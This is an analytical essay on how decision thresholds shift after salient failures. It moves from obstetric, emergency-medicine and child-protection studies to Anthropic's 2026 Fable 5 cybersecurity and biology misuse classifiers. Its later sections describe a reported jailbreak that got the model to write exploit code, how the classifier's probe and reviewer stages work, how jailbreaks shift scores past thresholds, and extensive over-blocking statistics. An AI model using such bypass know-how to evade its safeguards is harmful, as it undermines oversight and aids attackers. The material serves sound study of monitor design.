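The health economist Manasvini Singh found a smaller and much briefer effect in *Heuristics in the Delivery Room* (2021). According to UMass Amherst, Singh's university, the study covers 86,345 deliveries by 231 doctors at two hospitals over 21 years. It compares doctors' choices after deliveries with and without complications. When a vaginal delivery had complications, the doctor was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to perform a caesarean on the next patient. When a caesarean had complications, the doctor was 0.6 to 2.4 points more likely to deliver the next baby vaginally.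 The ranges come from different versions of the statistical model.

In The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, Singh gives upper estimates of about 23 potentially inappropriate caesareans and 50 potentially inappropriate vaginal deliveries per hospital per year. These are only "potentially" inappropriate because billing codes don't show which delivery method was right for a given woman.

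The best evidence that doctors weren't learning is how quickly they stopped reacting. In *Physicians' Flawed Heuristics in the Delivery Room*, a commentary on the study, Li and Colby (2021) point out that only the last delivery had an effect, not the second, third or fourth before it, and that the effect was gone when deliveries were more than 72 hours apart. A doctor who had learned something about caesareans would still know it the following week. The effect remained after Singh adjusted for similarity between patients, which Li and Colby acknowledge could justify switching, and it held up across 2,560 versions of the analysis. More experienced doctors switched more.

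The obstetricians switched in both directions, unlike the doctors in the warfarin study. One possible reason is that an obstetrician can't leave the patient untreated. The baby has to be delivered, and the doctor is involved whichever method is used.

Doctors can change their behaviour even when nobody has made a mistake. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) examined 416,720 visits for shortness of breath at American veterans' hospitals. In the ten days after a doctor diagnosed a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, that doctor's rate of testing other patients for clots rose by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 9%. Ly found no significant change in the next fifty days, and testing for unrelated conditions didn't rise. Lawsuits and guilt over a missed clot probably didn't cause the increase, because patients cannot sue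 these doctors for malpractice and the clots had been found. A vivid recent case seems to be enough to make doctors test more. Ly could not tell whether the extra tests were wasteful or whether the doctors had been testing too little before.

The same doubt applies to what doctors do after a missed diagnosis. *Why Clinicians Overtest* (2020), a review of earlier research, reports that clinicians test more aggressively after "recent medical blunders". So harm from not acting can change what doctors do after all, perhaps because ordering a test feels much less dangerous than prescribing warfarin. Singh thinks the extra testing may be useful if the doctor had been ordering too few tests.

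Being sued has less consistent effects. *Emergency Physician Practice Changes After Being Named in a Malpractice Claim* (2020) compared 65 accused emergency doctors with 140 similar colleagues in the same departments. It found no significant change in how intensively or how fast the accused doctors treated patients, though their patients became more satisfied. The sample is small, and the NBER's *Malpractice Allegations Alter Practice Patterns of Emergency Department Doctors* (2021) reports that a larger study of Florida's emergency doctors found changes.

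Hearing about a colleague's lawsuit could be enough to make doctors afraid of one, according to another review, *Behavioural Factors Associated with Fear of Litigation as a Driver for the Increased Use of Caesarean Sections*. But attempts to measure the effect on caesarean rates have given mixed results. Apparently nobody has tried to replicate either the warfarin study or Singh's on other patients, so each rests on a single set of data.

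### Care applications after the death of Peter Connelly

Peter Connelly, a toddler known in the press as Baby P, died of abuse in the London borough of Haringey in August 2007, although child protection workers had been in contact with his family for months. This miss later became notorious. In England, a council that believes a child is suffering significant harm at home can make a care application, which asks a family court for the power to decide where the child lives.

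Baby P's death and the publicity about it were fifteen months apart, so their effects can be separated. The law firm Irwin Mitchell notes in *Care proceedings and the Baby P effect* that care applications did not rise straight after the death. National news media first reported the case on 11 November 2008, which the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) used as the starting date for its study. Councils made 369 applications between 10 and 20 November, compared with 292 in the same days of 2007, according to The Independent's *'Baby P effect' causes sharp rise in care applications*. Monthly totals rose from 496 in October to 592 in November and 716 in December, according to CYP Now's *Care proceeding applications soar after Baby P case* (2009).

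The rise was also national. Over the next few years, the rate of applications fell in only 14 of the 152 councils responsible for child protection, so nearly all the councils that became more cautious had played no part in the original error. Unlike a bleed on warfarin, which changed the habits of the doctor who had prescribed it, this scandal changed the habits of people who had never met the child.

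However, some reported increases are exaggerated. The Independent's *Children in care numbers soar* (2009) said that applications had doubled in a year, from 368 in June 2008 to 784 in June 2009. But the average for 2007–08 was 527 a month, so June 2008 was unusually low, and June 2009 was about 49% above that average. A new court procedure, which required more preparation from councils, had begun in April 2008. It may have delayed some applications, so part of the later surge may have been a backlog.

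There is some direct evidence on the crucial question of whether the extra cases were well founded. Cafcass, the agency that represents children in English family courts, appoints an experienced social worker called a guardian to nearly every case. It asked guardians whether councils had gone to court too early, too late or at the right time. *Three weeks in November... three years on* (Guy, Blessington and Green, 2012) reports their answers for applications made in November 2008 and November 2011.

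| Guardians' view of the application | November 2008 | November 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Premature | 2% | 4% |
| Well timed | 54% | 67% |
| Late | 44% | 29% |

Councils made 10,218 applications in 2011–12, up from 6,323 in 2007–08, so the additional cases made up about 38% of the 2011–12 total. If most of them had been false alarms, guardians should have called far more than 4% premature. Most guardians in the first survey thought that councils had finally acted on cases that already met the legal standard, rather than lowering it. In the terms used here, the working threshold fell, but from a level at which councils had been leaving many children at home too long.

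This evidence has weaknesses. Only 55 of 269 guardians answered the first survey, although 82% of those eligible answered the second. Guardians are social workers who see the same news coverage as everyone else, so their own idea of "premature" may have shifted along with the councils' threshold. They also see only the cases that reach court. Cafcass said in 2009 that some social workers were referring "lower level concerns" for fear of "under-reacting", The Independent reported. A surge of weak suspicions at that earlier stage could have burdened many families without showing up in the guardians' answers. The share of cases in which guardians saw an alternative to going to court rose from 10% to 15%, as one would expect if the threshold fell, but the 10% figure comes from only seven cases.

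Even well-founded cases can overload a system. CYP Now's *"Baby P effect" leads to independent guardian delays* reported that a smaller share of children were getting a guardian within two days. Such delays might eventually make decisions worse as well as slower.

Unlike the effect among obstetricians, this one did not fade. Cafcass received 1,092 applications in December 2015, and Solicitors Journal's *The rising demand of care applications* noted that the widely expected decline had never come. After seven years, other causes were probably contributing. But councils can also build a lesson into their procedures, where it no longer depends on anyone's memory. About half of the guardians who gave written views in 2012 still mentioned Peter Connelly when explaining the rise. His case is therefore good evidence that publicity can move a threshold quickly and widely, though it does little to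 show that publicity moves one too far.

### What carries over to automated classifiers

A misuse classifier with a fixed threshold won't react to a bad case as an obstetrician does, because the outcome of one request doesn't affect how it treats the next. The people who choose its threshold might react, and their choices matter more than any single doctor's. Singh's doctors switched at different times and in opposite directions, so many of their shifts would have cancelled out, and each lasted at most a few days. A company's new threshold applies to every user at once and stays until somebody changes it. In this respect a company is more like the English councils, and its competitors may react to its scandals as other councils reacted to Haringey's.

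The asymmetry between action and omission is harder to apply to AI, because it depends on what people regard as the action. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, the company's product has acted, while a refusal looks like an omission. Reluctance to cause harm by acting would then push the company towards over-refusal. But reporting someone to the police is an action and staying silent is an omission, so the same reluctance would lead to too few reports. Liability and publicity could strengthen or reverse either tendency.

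Companies could improve on the design of the warfarin study by running the old and new versions of a classifier on the same stored requests, which is a cleaner comparison than one between two different patients. An unrelated classifier could serve as a control, as the ACE inhibitors did. If a company tightened its cybersecurity classifier after a hacking incident but left its biology classifier alone, a general rise in caution would be unlikely to explain the change. To find out whether the newly blocked requests should have been blocked, the company would also need something like the guardians' survey, in which people with no stake in the threshold examine a random sample of them.

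## A reported bypass and the tightening of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tightened a cybersecurity classifier in July 2026 and loosened it over the following months. Like the English councils, Anthropic tightened after a miss, but this one hurt nobody, and few people had heard of it until the US government reacted. Anthropic has explained its changes in some detail but has published few of the rates that would show how far the threshold moved.

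### A strict launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which was better than all but the most skilled security experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use), according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, but Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone because it had much stronger safeguards.

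The main safeguard was a misuse classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later version, Fable 5.1, describes a two-stage process. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags any conversation related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reviews the flagged conversations, and the decision to block depends on both its output and the probe's. Most conversations never reach the second stage, which presumably saves a lot of computing, but neither do harmful requests that the probe misses.

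When the classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, handles it instead, and the user gets a notice. A programmer whose harmless request is blocked therefore still gets an answer, while an attacker whose request is caught gets no more help than Opus 4.8 would give. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the classifier fired so consistently on hacking tasks that the company treats the model's abilities on those tasks as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

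Anthropic also made its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose, much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. One purpose of the margin is to make jailbreaks harder. The hypothetical classifier from earlier, with a d' of 3, catches 93% of harmful requests at c = 0. If a jailbreak lowers the scores of harmful requests by one standard deviation, the same threshold catches only 69% of them. Lowering the threshold to c = −0.77, as calculated from the scores before the jailbreak, brings that back up to 90%, but the share of harmless requests blocked rises from 7% to 23%.

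Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks something inside the safety margin, which is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. A wider margin helps most when a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score only slightly. If a jailbreak lowered the harmful requests' scores in the example by all three standard deviations, they would match those of harmless requests and no threshold could separate the two. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

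The launch announcement also said that under 5% of sessions triggered any of the classifiers, including those for biology. This average is a poor guide to how often security professionals triggered them, since most sessions have nothing to do with security. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the security training organization SANS Institute, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards were stricter than ideal and said it would refine them after the launch. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to restrict the model.

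### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in its first days and found a way past its safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon reported the finding to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that other companies' models were a concern too.

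The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. In a letter shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

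The government has said little about its reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. S&P Global (2026) reports that at a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, was asked about Jassy's role. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

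Anthropic, however, says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the July change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true. CAISI may have run those tests after the order, and a government that regards a single miss as a disaster may find even very strong safeguards too weak.

Officials may also have wanted to restrict the model before they learned of the bypass. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports an official's claim to Axios that the administration had already pressed Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had declined. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos and then learned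 that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic had also fallen out with the Pentagon over the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. If officials already wanted to restrict the model, Amazon's finding influenced them less than the timing suggests.

In the negotiations that followed, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. When a classifier's scores for harmful and harmless requests overlap, it can catch every harmful request only by blocking everything, so taken literally, officials were demanding a ban. Anthropic objected to the order on similar grounds, arguing that every model on the market is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so withdrawing a model whenever somebody finds one would mean withdrawing them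 all.

Members of both parties criticised the order at the July hearing. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, worried about ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler confirmed no other department had reviewed the order and said none had needed to.

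Lawyers and security specialists had other objections. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export-control law, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Stokel-Walker's *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (2026) pointed out that defenders and attackers need the same tools. For defenders, the shutdown had the same effect as a classifier's false positives, because it blocked every harmless request to Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

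### What the new classifier blocked

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had worked closely with officials to train a new version of the classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The new version blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic said it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

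Anthropic gave a figure for the classifier's catches but not for its false alarms, which are usually the easier error to measure, so the size of their increase is unknown. Trade publications repeated the catch figure, including Infosecurity Magazine in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). A lower threshold could explain both the catches and the extra false alarms, but Anthropic retrained the classifier instead of just moving its threshold, so the classifier probably also became better at recognising this technique. Without false-alarm rates from before and after, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from the threshold and how much from better recognition.

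It's also unclear whether the extra blocking prevented any harm. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If an attacker can get the same result from another model, failing to block a request adds almost no harm.

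The fallback makes the new block look even odder. A request that the classifier caught went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could do the same work. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped it, the user might have got the same answer anyway.

After the relaunch, Anthropic published four categories of cybersecurity use and said which it wanted the classifier to block. Anthropic prohibits uses such as ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits or penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It generally prefers to allow "low-risk dual use", though it still blocked a large fraction of these requests as part of the safety margin. It doesn't intend to block benign work such as debugging.

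Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find counts as low-risk dual use, so by Anthropic's account, most of what the Amazon researchers obtained was probably harmless. The 99% therefore mostly measures how reliably the new classifier blocks requests that Anthropic would rather allow, which is not a hit rate in the sense used here.

The bypass may have been more dangerous than Anthropic's comparison suggested. The comparison covered only what the technique had produced, and it might be able to produce more. The underlying model could find some vulnerabilities that no other widely available model could, and Anthropic wanted to keep those from attackers. It's difficult to block only the dangerous searches, because a request to search code for flaws looks the same whether the flaws are easy or hard to find. Jailbreak users are also more likely than the average user to be planning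 an attack, although such a strict classifier gives honest programmers a reason to look for a way round it too. Anthropic ran the comparison itself while trying to get its product back on sale. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, but they haven't published evidence for this.

### Narrower rules or better detection

Anthropic soon changed what it blocked. Claude Opus 5, a cheaper and less capable model than Fable, came out on 24 July, according to the security company MindFort. Anthropic said that the new model's cybersecurity safeguards matched Fable 5's, except that anyone could now use it to find vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The safeguards still blocked looking for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches users. Defenders usually have the source code of what they're defending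 and attackers often don't, so this rule helps defenders more than attackers.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same permission. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The software vendor Waxell quotes Anthropic as saying that this is an average for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compared with Fable 5's previous safeguards.

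Three changes could produce such a fall. Anthropic could have narrowed the classifier's scope so that it no longer targets some requests. The classifier could have become more accurate on the rest. Or Anthropic could have loosened the threshold and accepted that the classifier would miss more harmful requests. The scope certainly changed, and Anthropic's tests show that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer defensive searches for vulnerabilities than Fable 5 did. Allowing those searches reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

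Anthropic also tested a sample of purely defensive coding sessions, such as fixing known flaws or responding to an attack. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work, which Anthropic had never intended to block, than Fable 5 had. Fable 5.1's classifier still caught essentially everything in Anthropic's set of known harmful requests. It also held up about as well as Fable 5's against an automated attacker that could make 400 attempts at each task, going back and trying again whenever the classifier blocked it. Fewer false alarms with about the same catch rate means a higher d', so scope alone doesn't explain the difference between the two classifiers.

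But d' can rise without any improvement in the detector. Searches for vulnerabilities resemble ordinary debugging, so while Anthropic wanted to block them, many of the requests on its harmful list looked harmless. Taking them off the list raises the average score of the remaining harmful requests, which moves it further from the average for harmless ones. Anthropic says its revised policy let it reduce false alarms on benign work. Part of the improvement in detection therefore comes from the narrower scope, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 60% came from each.

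Opus 5 helps show how much the safety margin matters. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5 to have about 85% fewer interventions than Fable 5, partly because the company had tuned the classifiers to be less restrictive. For every 100 interventions on Fable 5, there would be about 15 on Opus 5, compared with about 40 on Fable 5.1, even though both newer models allow the same source code searches. If the two figures are comparable, most of the gap probably comes from the margin. Anthropic confirms that it chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because that model is better at hacking.

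| Release | Date in 2026 | Change to the cybersecurity safeguards | Anthropic's figure for interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Largest safety margin so far | Under 5% of sessions, all classifiers together |
| Fable 5 again | 1 July | New classifier for the reported technique | More false alarms in coding, no figure |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | Source-code searches allowed, smaller margin | About 85% fewer than Fable 5 |
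| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Source-code searches allowed, fewer blocks on defensive coding | About 60% fewer than Fable 5 in Claude Code |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Penetration testing and exploit writing still blocked | About 60% fewer than Fable 5.1 |

The loosening could have gone too far, since complaints had been pushing Anthropic in that direction. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, in the newsletter The Batch, presented Opus 5 as an answer to complaints about Fable, and Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. But outside testing has so far found little sign of more misses. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and got no working exploit from it alone. In four sessions it got one, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. The security company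 Gray Swan asked for harmful or dual-use information in 200 ways, and its automated attacker got something useful from two of them, both dual-use. These tests can't show what real attackers have managed since September.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the release of Fable 5.2 to 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally robust. Combined with the earlier 60% figure, this would mean Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as many of these requests as Fable 5 did, but that estimate is rough because the earlier figure was an expected average for Claude Code and the newer one is a result across three products.

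The second fall is harder to attribute to scope, because the tasks Pogorelec lists as blocked on Fable 5.2, penetration testing and exploit generation, were already blocked on Fable 5.1. So either the classifier improved or the threshold loosened. Some of the people most likely to trigger the classifier may also have stopped using Fable, since Anthropic had expanded its vetted access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the company had also begun to offer defenders finished results, such as patches, without direct access to the model.

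Some independent evidence suggests that detection improved. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a monitor, in use since June, that prompts Claude after each response to assess whether the conversation looked harmful. On Fable 5, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the highest-priority ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these percentages correspond to a d' of about 3.1 and 3.9. The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so a harmful conversation that both miss counts as a success. The monitor runs too late to block the response it assesses, but Zhang and colleagues say it has helped them improve their other classifiers. It is unclear how much it contributed to the fall in blocks.

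### The price of getting the model back

Amazon's report was weak evidence for a stricter threshold. Anthropic had said at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, and this one produced nothing that weaker models couldn't. Anthropic knew of no harm from it. So the report gave little reason to think that attacks were more common than Anthropic had assumed, or that a missed attack would do more damage. It showed that the classifier was less sensitive to one kind of disguise than it should have been, which is a much better reason to retrain it on that technique than to interrupt ordinary debugging more often, especially when the safety margin was already the largest Anthropic had ever used.

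One can still defend the change as a precaution. Nobody had established how much further the technique could go, each false alarm did fairly little harm because of the fallback, and a classifier built in under three weeks was bound to be crude. I would find this defence more persuasive if Anthropic had relied on it, but the company described the reported behaviour as routine defensive work and then blocked it anyway.

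The export-control order is a better explanation. After 12 June, Anthropic could lose the whole product over any miss that reached the government, however little harm the miss did. Because misses became far more damaging to the company without becoming more dangerous to the public, a threshold that serves Anthropic's interests can be too strict for everyone else's. The pressure extends to its competitors, since Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate before a release. It is less likely that Anthropic had become more cautious in general, because the company described no matching change to its biology safeguards when Fable 5 returned, and it loosened the cybersecurity rules for Opus 5 only three weeks later.

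So Anthropic made the July change mainly to get the model back. The change was probably also an overcorrection relative to the harm it could prevent, since most of what Amazon's researchers had obtained was within the rules. It was apparently a short one, because by September the classifier was raising fewer false alarms than at the June launch. Anthropic's decision was still reasonable, because a Fable 5 that interrupts more debugging sessions is more useful than no Fable 5. The government's order looks like the larger overcorrection, unless officials had evidence about the bypass that they haven't published.

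Anthropic has already tested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the same kind of defensive coding sessions. It could run the June and July versions of Fable 5's classifier on those sessions to measure how many more harmless requests the classifier blocked because of the reported bypass.

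## Complaints about over-blocking and the loosening of biology safeguards

Fable 5's biology classifier also launched with a very strict threshold, and users complained from the first day. Anthropic loosened the threshold in August 2026. Several outsiders had counted the false alarms by then. Anthropic described how it made the change but published almost nothing about misses.

### Blocking biology on purpose

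Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. One reason was a test in which the underlying model, without training for the task, beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The same skill could help someone design a gene therapy or a dangerous virus.

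Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples of how much harmless and harmful work overlap. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a blood pressure drug, they isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic thought waiting for a classifier that could handle such cases would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it launched with "almost all biology queries blocked". Biologists would have been using Opus 4.8 during the delay anyway, so the blocks left them little worse off than waiting would have, though those who had just read about the new model's scientific abilities were probably still disappointed.

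Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, collected complaints the day after the launch. Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session, including one where the only input was "hello!". The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the word "cancer" set off the classifier. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade on 10 June but got a normal answer within days. Anthropic told Claburn on the evening of 10 June that it had made the safeguards too strict and was working to reduce false positives for biological research.

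Anthropic intended some of these blocks, since a classifier meant to block almost all biology should block a question about protein, even if the result looks silly. But no policy calls for blocking "Hello!" Famulare said that no files or code had been loaded, so the classifier may have reacted to something else attached to the account or malfunctioned.

### What outside testers counted

Anecdotes can't give a false-alarm rate, because people don't report the questions that get through. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test posted without a name or date on a site called seconds0, measured one. Because the source is anonymous, it helps that the method is simple enough for anyone to repeat. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, and gave all 120 to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

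Opus 4.8 answered every question. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43: all 15 on high-school biology, 11 on virology, nine on college chemistry and eight on college medicine. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The classifiers blocked no questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

The overall rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects tested, since all the blocks were in four of the eight. The tester also emphasized that high-school biology was blocked more often than virology, but with 15 questions in each, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten even if the classifier blocked both subjects equally often. Since Anthropic meant to block nearly all biology, the odd result is that four virology questions got through.

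*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test by doctors and researchers, mostly at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. During the four days before the government's order took Fable 5 offline, they entered 500 questions of the kind people type into search engines. Fable 5 sent 243 of them to Opus 4.8 and stopped partway through answering another 21. Stopping partway may be worse than a fallback, because the reader can be left with a frightening statement but not the qualification that would have followed.

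Questions containing "cancer" fell back 27 times out of 30, but questions about diagnosis or treatment did so only once in 55. "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" fell back to Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 answered the same question about high blood pressure. Adiniaev and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacted to disease vocabulary, although their design can't separate the effect of a question's wording from that of its subject. If they are right, the classifier had plenty of room to improve at distinguishing between health questions.

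The third test came after Fable 5 returned in July. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's results on eight sets of medical questions. The worst result was on RareBench, where a model must suggest diagnoses from a list of a patient's symptoms.

| Test | Questions | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
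| Anonymous test | 120 exam questions, eight subjects | 43 (36%) | 0 |
| Adiniaev and colleagues | 500 consumer health questions | 243 (49%) | Not tested |
| Okonkwo and colleagues, MedQA | 1,273 medical licensing questions | 222 (17%) | 0.4% |
| Okonkwo and colleagues, RareBench | 1,122 rare-disease cases | 1,115 (99%) | 0 |

Rewording the RareBench prompt unblocked only about 9% of the blocked cases. Fable 5 was usually at least as accurate as the other models on the questions it answered, so a ranking that counted blocks as wrong answers would have made Anthropic's best public model look like a step backwards.

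Okonkwo and colleagues were puzzled that none of their blocked questions went to Opus 4.8, since Anthropic had described a fallback. The system card probably explains why. Anthropic's own apps fall back automatically, but the Messages API, which developers use to connect their software to the model, blocks a flagged request unless the developer has set up a fallback. A false alarm from the same classifier therefore did more damage in a hospital's software than in Anthropic's chat window.

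### The update of 7 August

Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for which content to block and which to allow. The new rules described harmless uses in detail so that the classifier could learn to allow them. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier on it, and checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research (work that could be used for good or harm).

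In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Anthropic expected users to notice the difference mainly on everyday health questions, lab results and schoolwork, and doctors to get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

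Complaints may have sped up the loosening, but they can't be the whole explanation. At launch, before the public had used the model, Anthropic promised to narrow the biology safeguards as soon as possible. It also had an obvious commercial reason to do so. The best evidence that complaints mattered is the quick admission on 10 June, and perhaps the sudden change in how Fable 5 handled "What is protein?", if that wasn't chance.

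Anthropic also had not decided that misses were less serious. In August it still thought Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable elsewhere, and it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes. Loosening the safeguards can therefore be justified only if the classifier had improved or the original threshold was too strict.

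### What an 85% fall leaves open

Anthropic gave no hit rate or miss rate for either version of the classifier. It said the new one would "generally trigger" on dangerous research, which could mean catching 90% of that research or 99.9%.

Nearly all flags are false alarms, so an 85% fall in fallbacks means far fewer blocks on honest users, but the change in misses could vary widely. Suppose the old classifier had a d' of 3 and blocked half of all harmless biology questions, roughly the share Adiniaev and colleagues found for health questions. An 85% fall would lower that share to 7.5%. The table shows three ways this could happen, assuming two bell curves of equal width.

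| Hypothetical classifier | d' | c | Harmless questions blocked | Misses per 10,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 3.0 | −1.50 | 50% | 14 |
| Looser threshold, same detection | 3.0 | −0.06 | 7.5% | 590 |
| Better detection, somewhat looser threshold | 4.4 | −0.78 | 7.5% | 14 |
| Much better detection, same threshold | 5.9 | −1.50 | 7.5% | Under 1 |

Misses could have risen about fortyfold, stayed the same or almost disappeared, and users would have noticed the same improvement in each case.

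Even an unchanged miss rate wouldn't quite show that the new threshold is right. If c = −1.50 was the best setting for the old classifier, the formula for c* puts the best setting for a d' of 4.4 at about −1.0, provided the base rate and the weight given to each kind of error haven't changed. At that setting, the new classifier would block 11% of harmless questions and miss about 6 harmful requests in 10,000. A company should normally use part of an improvement in detection to catch more harm. Using all of it to block fewer harmless questions implies giving misses less weight than before. Anthropic had a fair reason to do that, since it had called its launch safeguards stricter than ideal.

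*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs, shows how much it helps to report a second error rate. It covers three Claude models' responses to 844 biological sequences, some of them toxins. If a refusal to engage counts as a flag, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 each flagged 83% of the toxins, but Sonnet 5 also flagged 38% of the harmless sequences and Opus 4.8 only 8%. The corresponding values of d' are about 1.3 and 2.4, so Opus 4.8 was much better at distinguishing toxins from harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised almost no false alarms, but it also flagged none of the toxins.

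Anthropic's description of the August update suggests both a looser threshold and better detection. Its diagram shows harmless content on the left and harmful content on the right, with the boundary for blocking moving to the right, which loosens the threshold. The text attributes the change to a classifier that had become better at spotting subtle differences. Some real improvement is plausible, given how unevenly the June version treated similar health questions. But Anthropic also shrank its safety margin, which depends more on loosening the threshold than on improving the classifier.

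Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how often each version catches the same set of harmful requests. Outsiders could check the false alarms by repeating the 500 health questions, though apparently nobody has published such a rerun. If the 85% reduction applied equally to those questions, about 36 would now fall back instead of 243.

The biology update also didn't end over-blocking in general. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tests models on puzzles whose questions are hidden inside stories. Content filters blocked Fable 5 on 206 of 600 attempts and the later Fable 5.1 on 585. A classifier may mistake a hidden question for an attempt to disguise a forbidden one.

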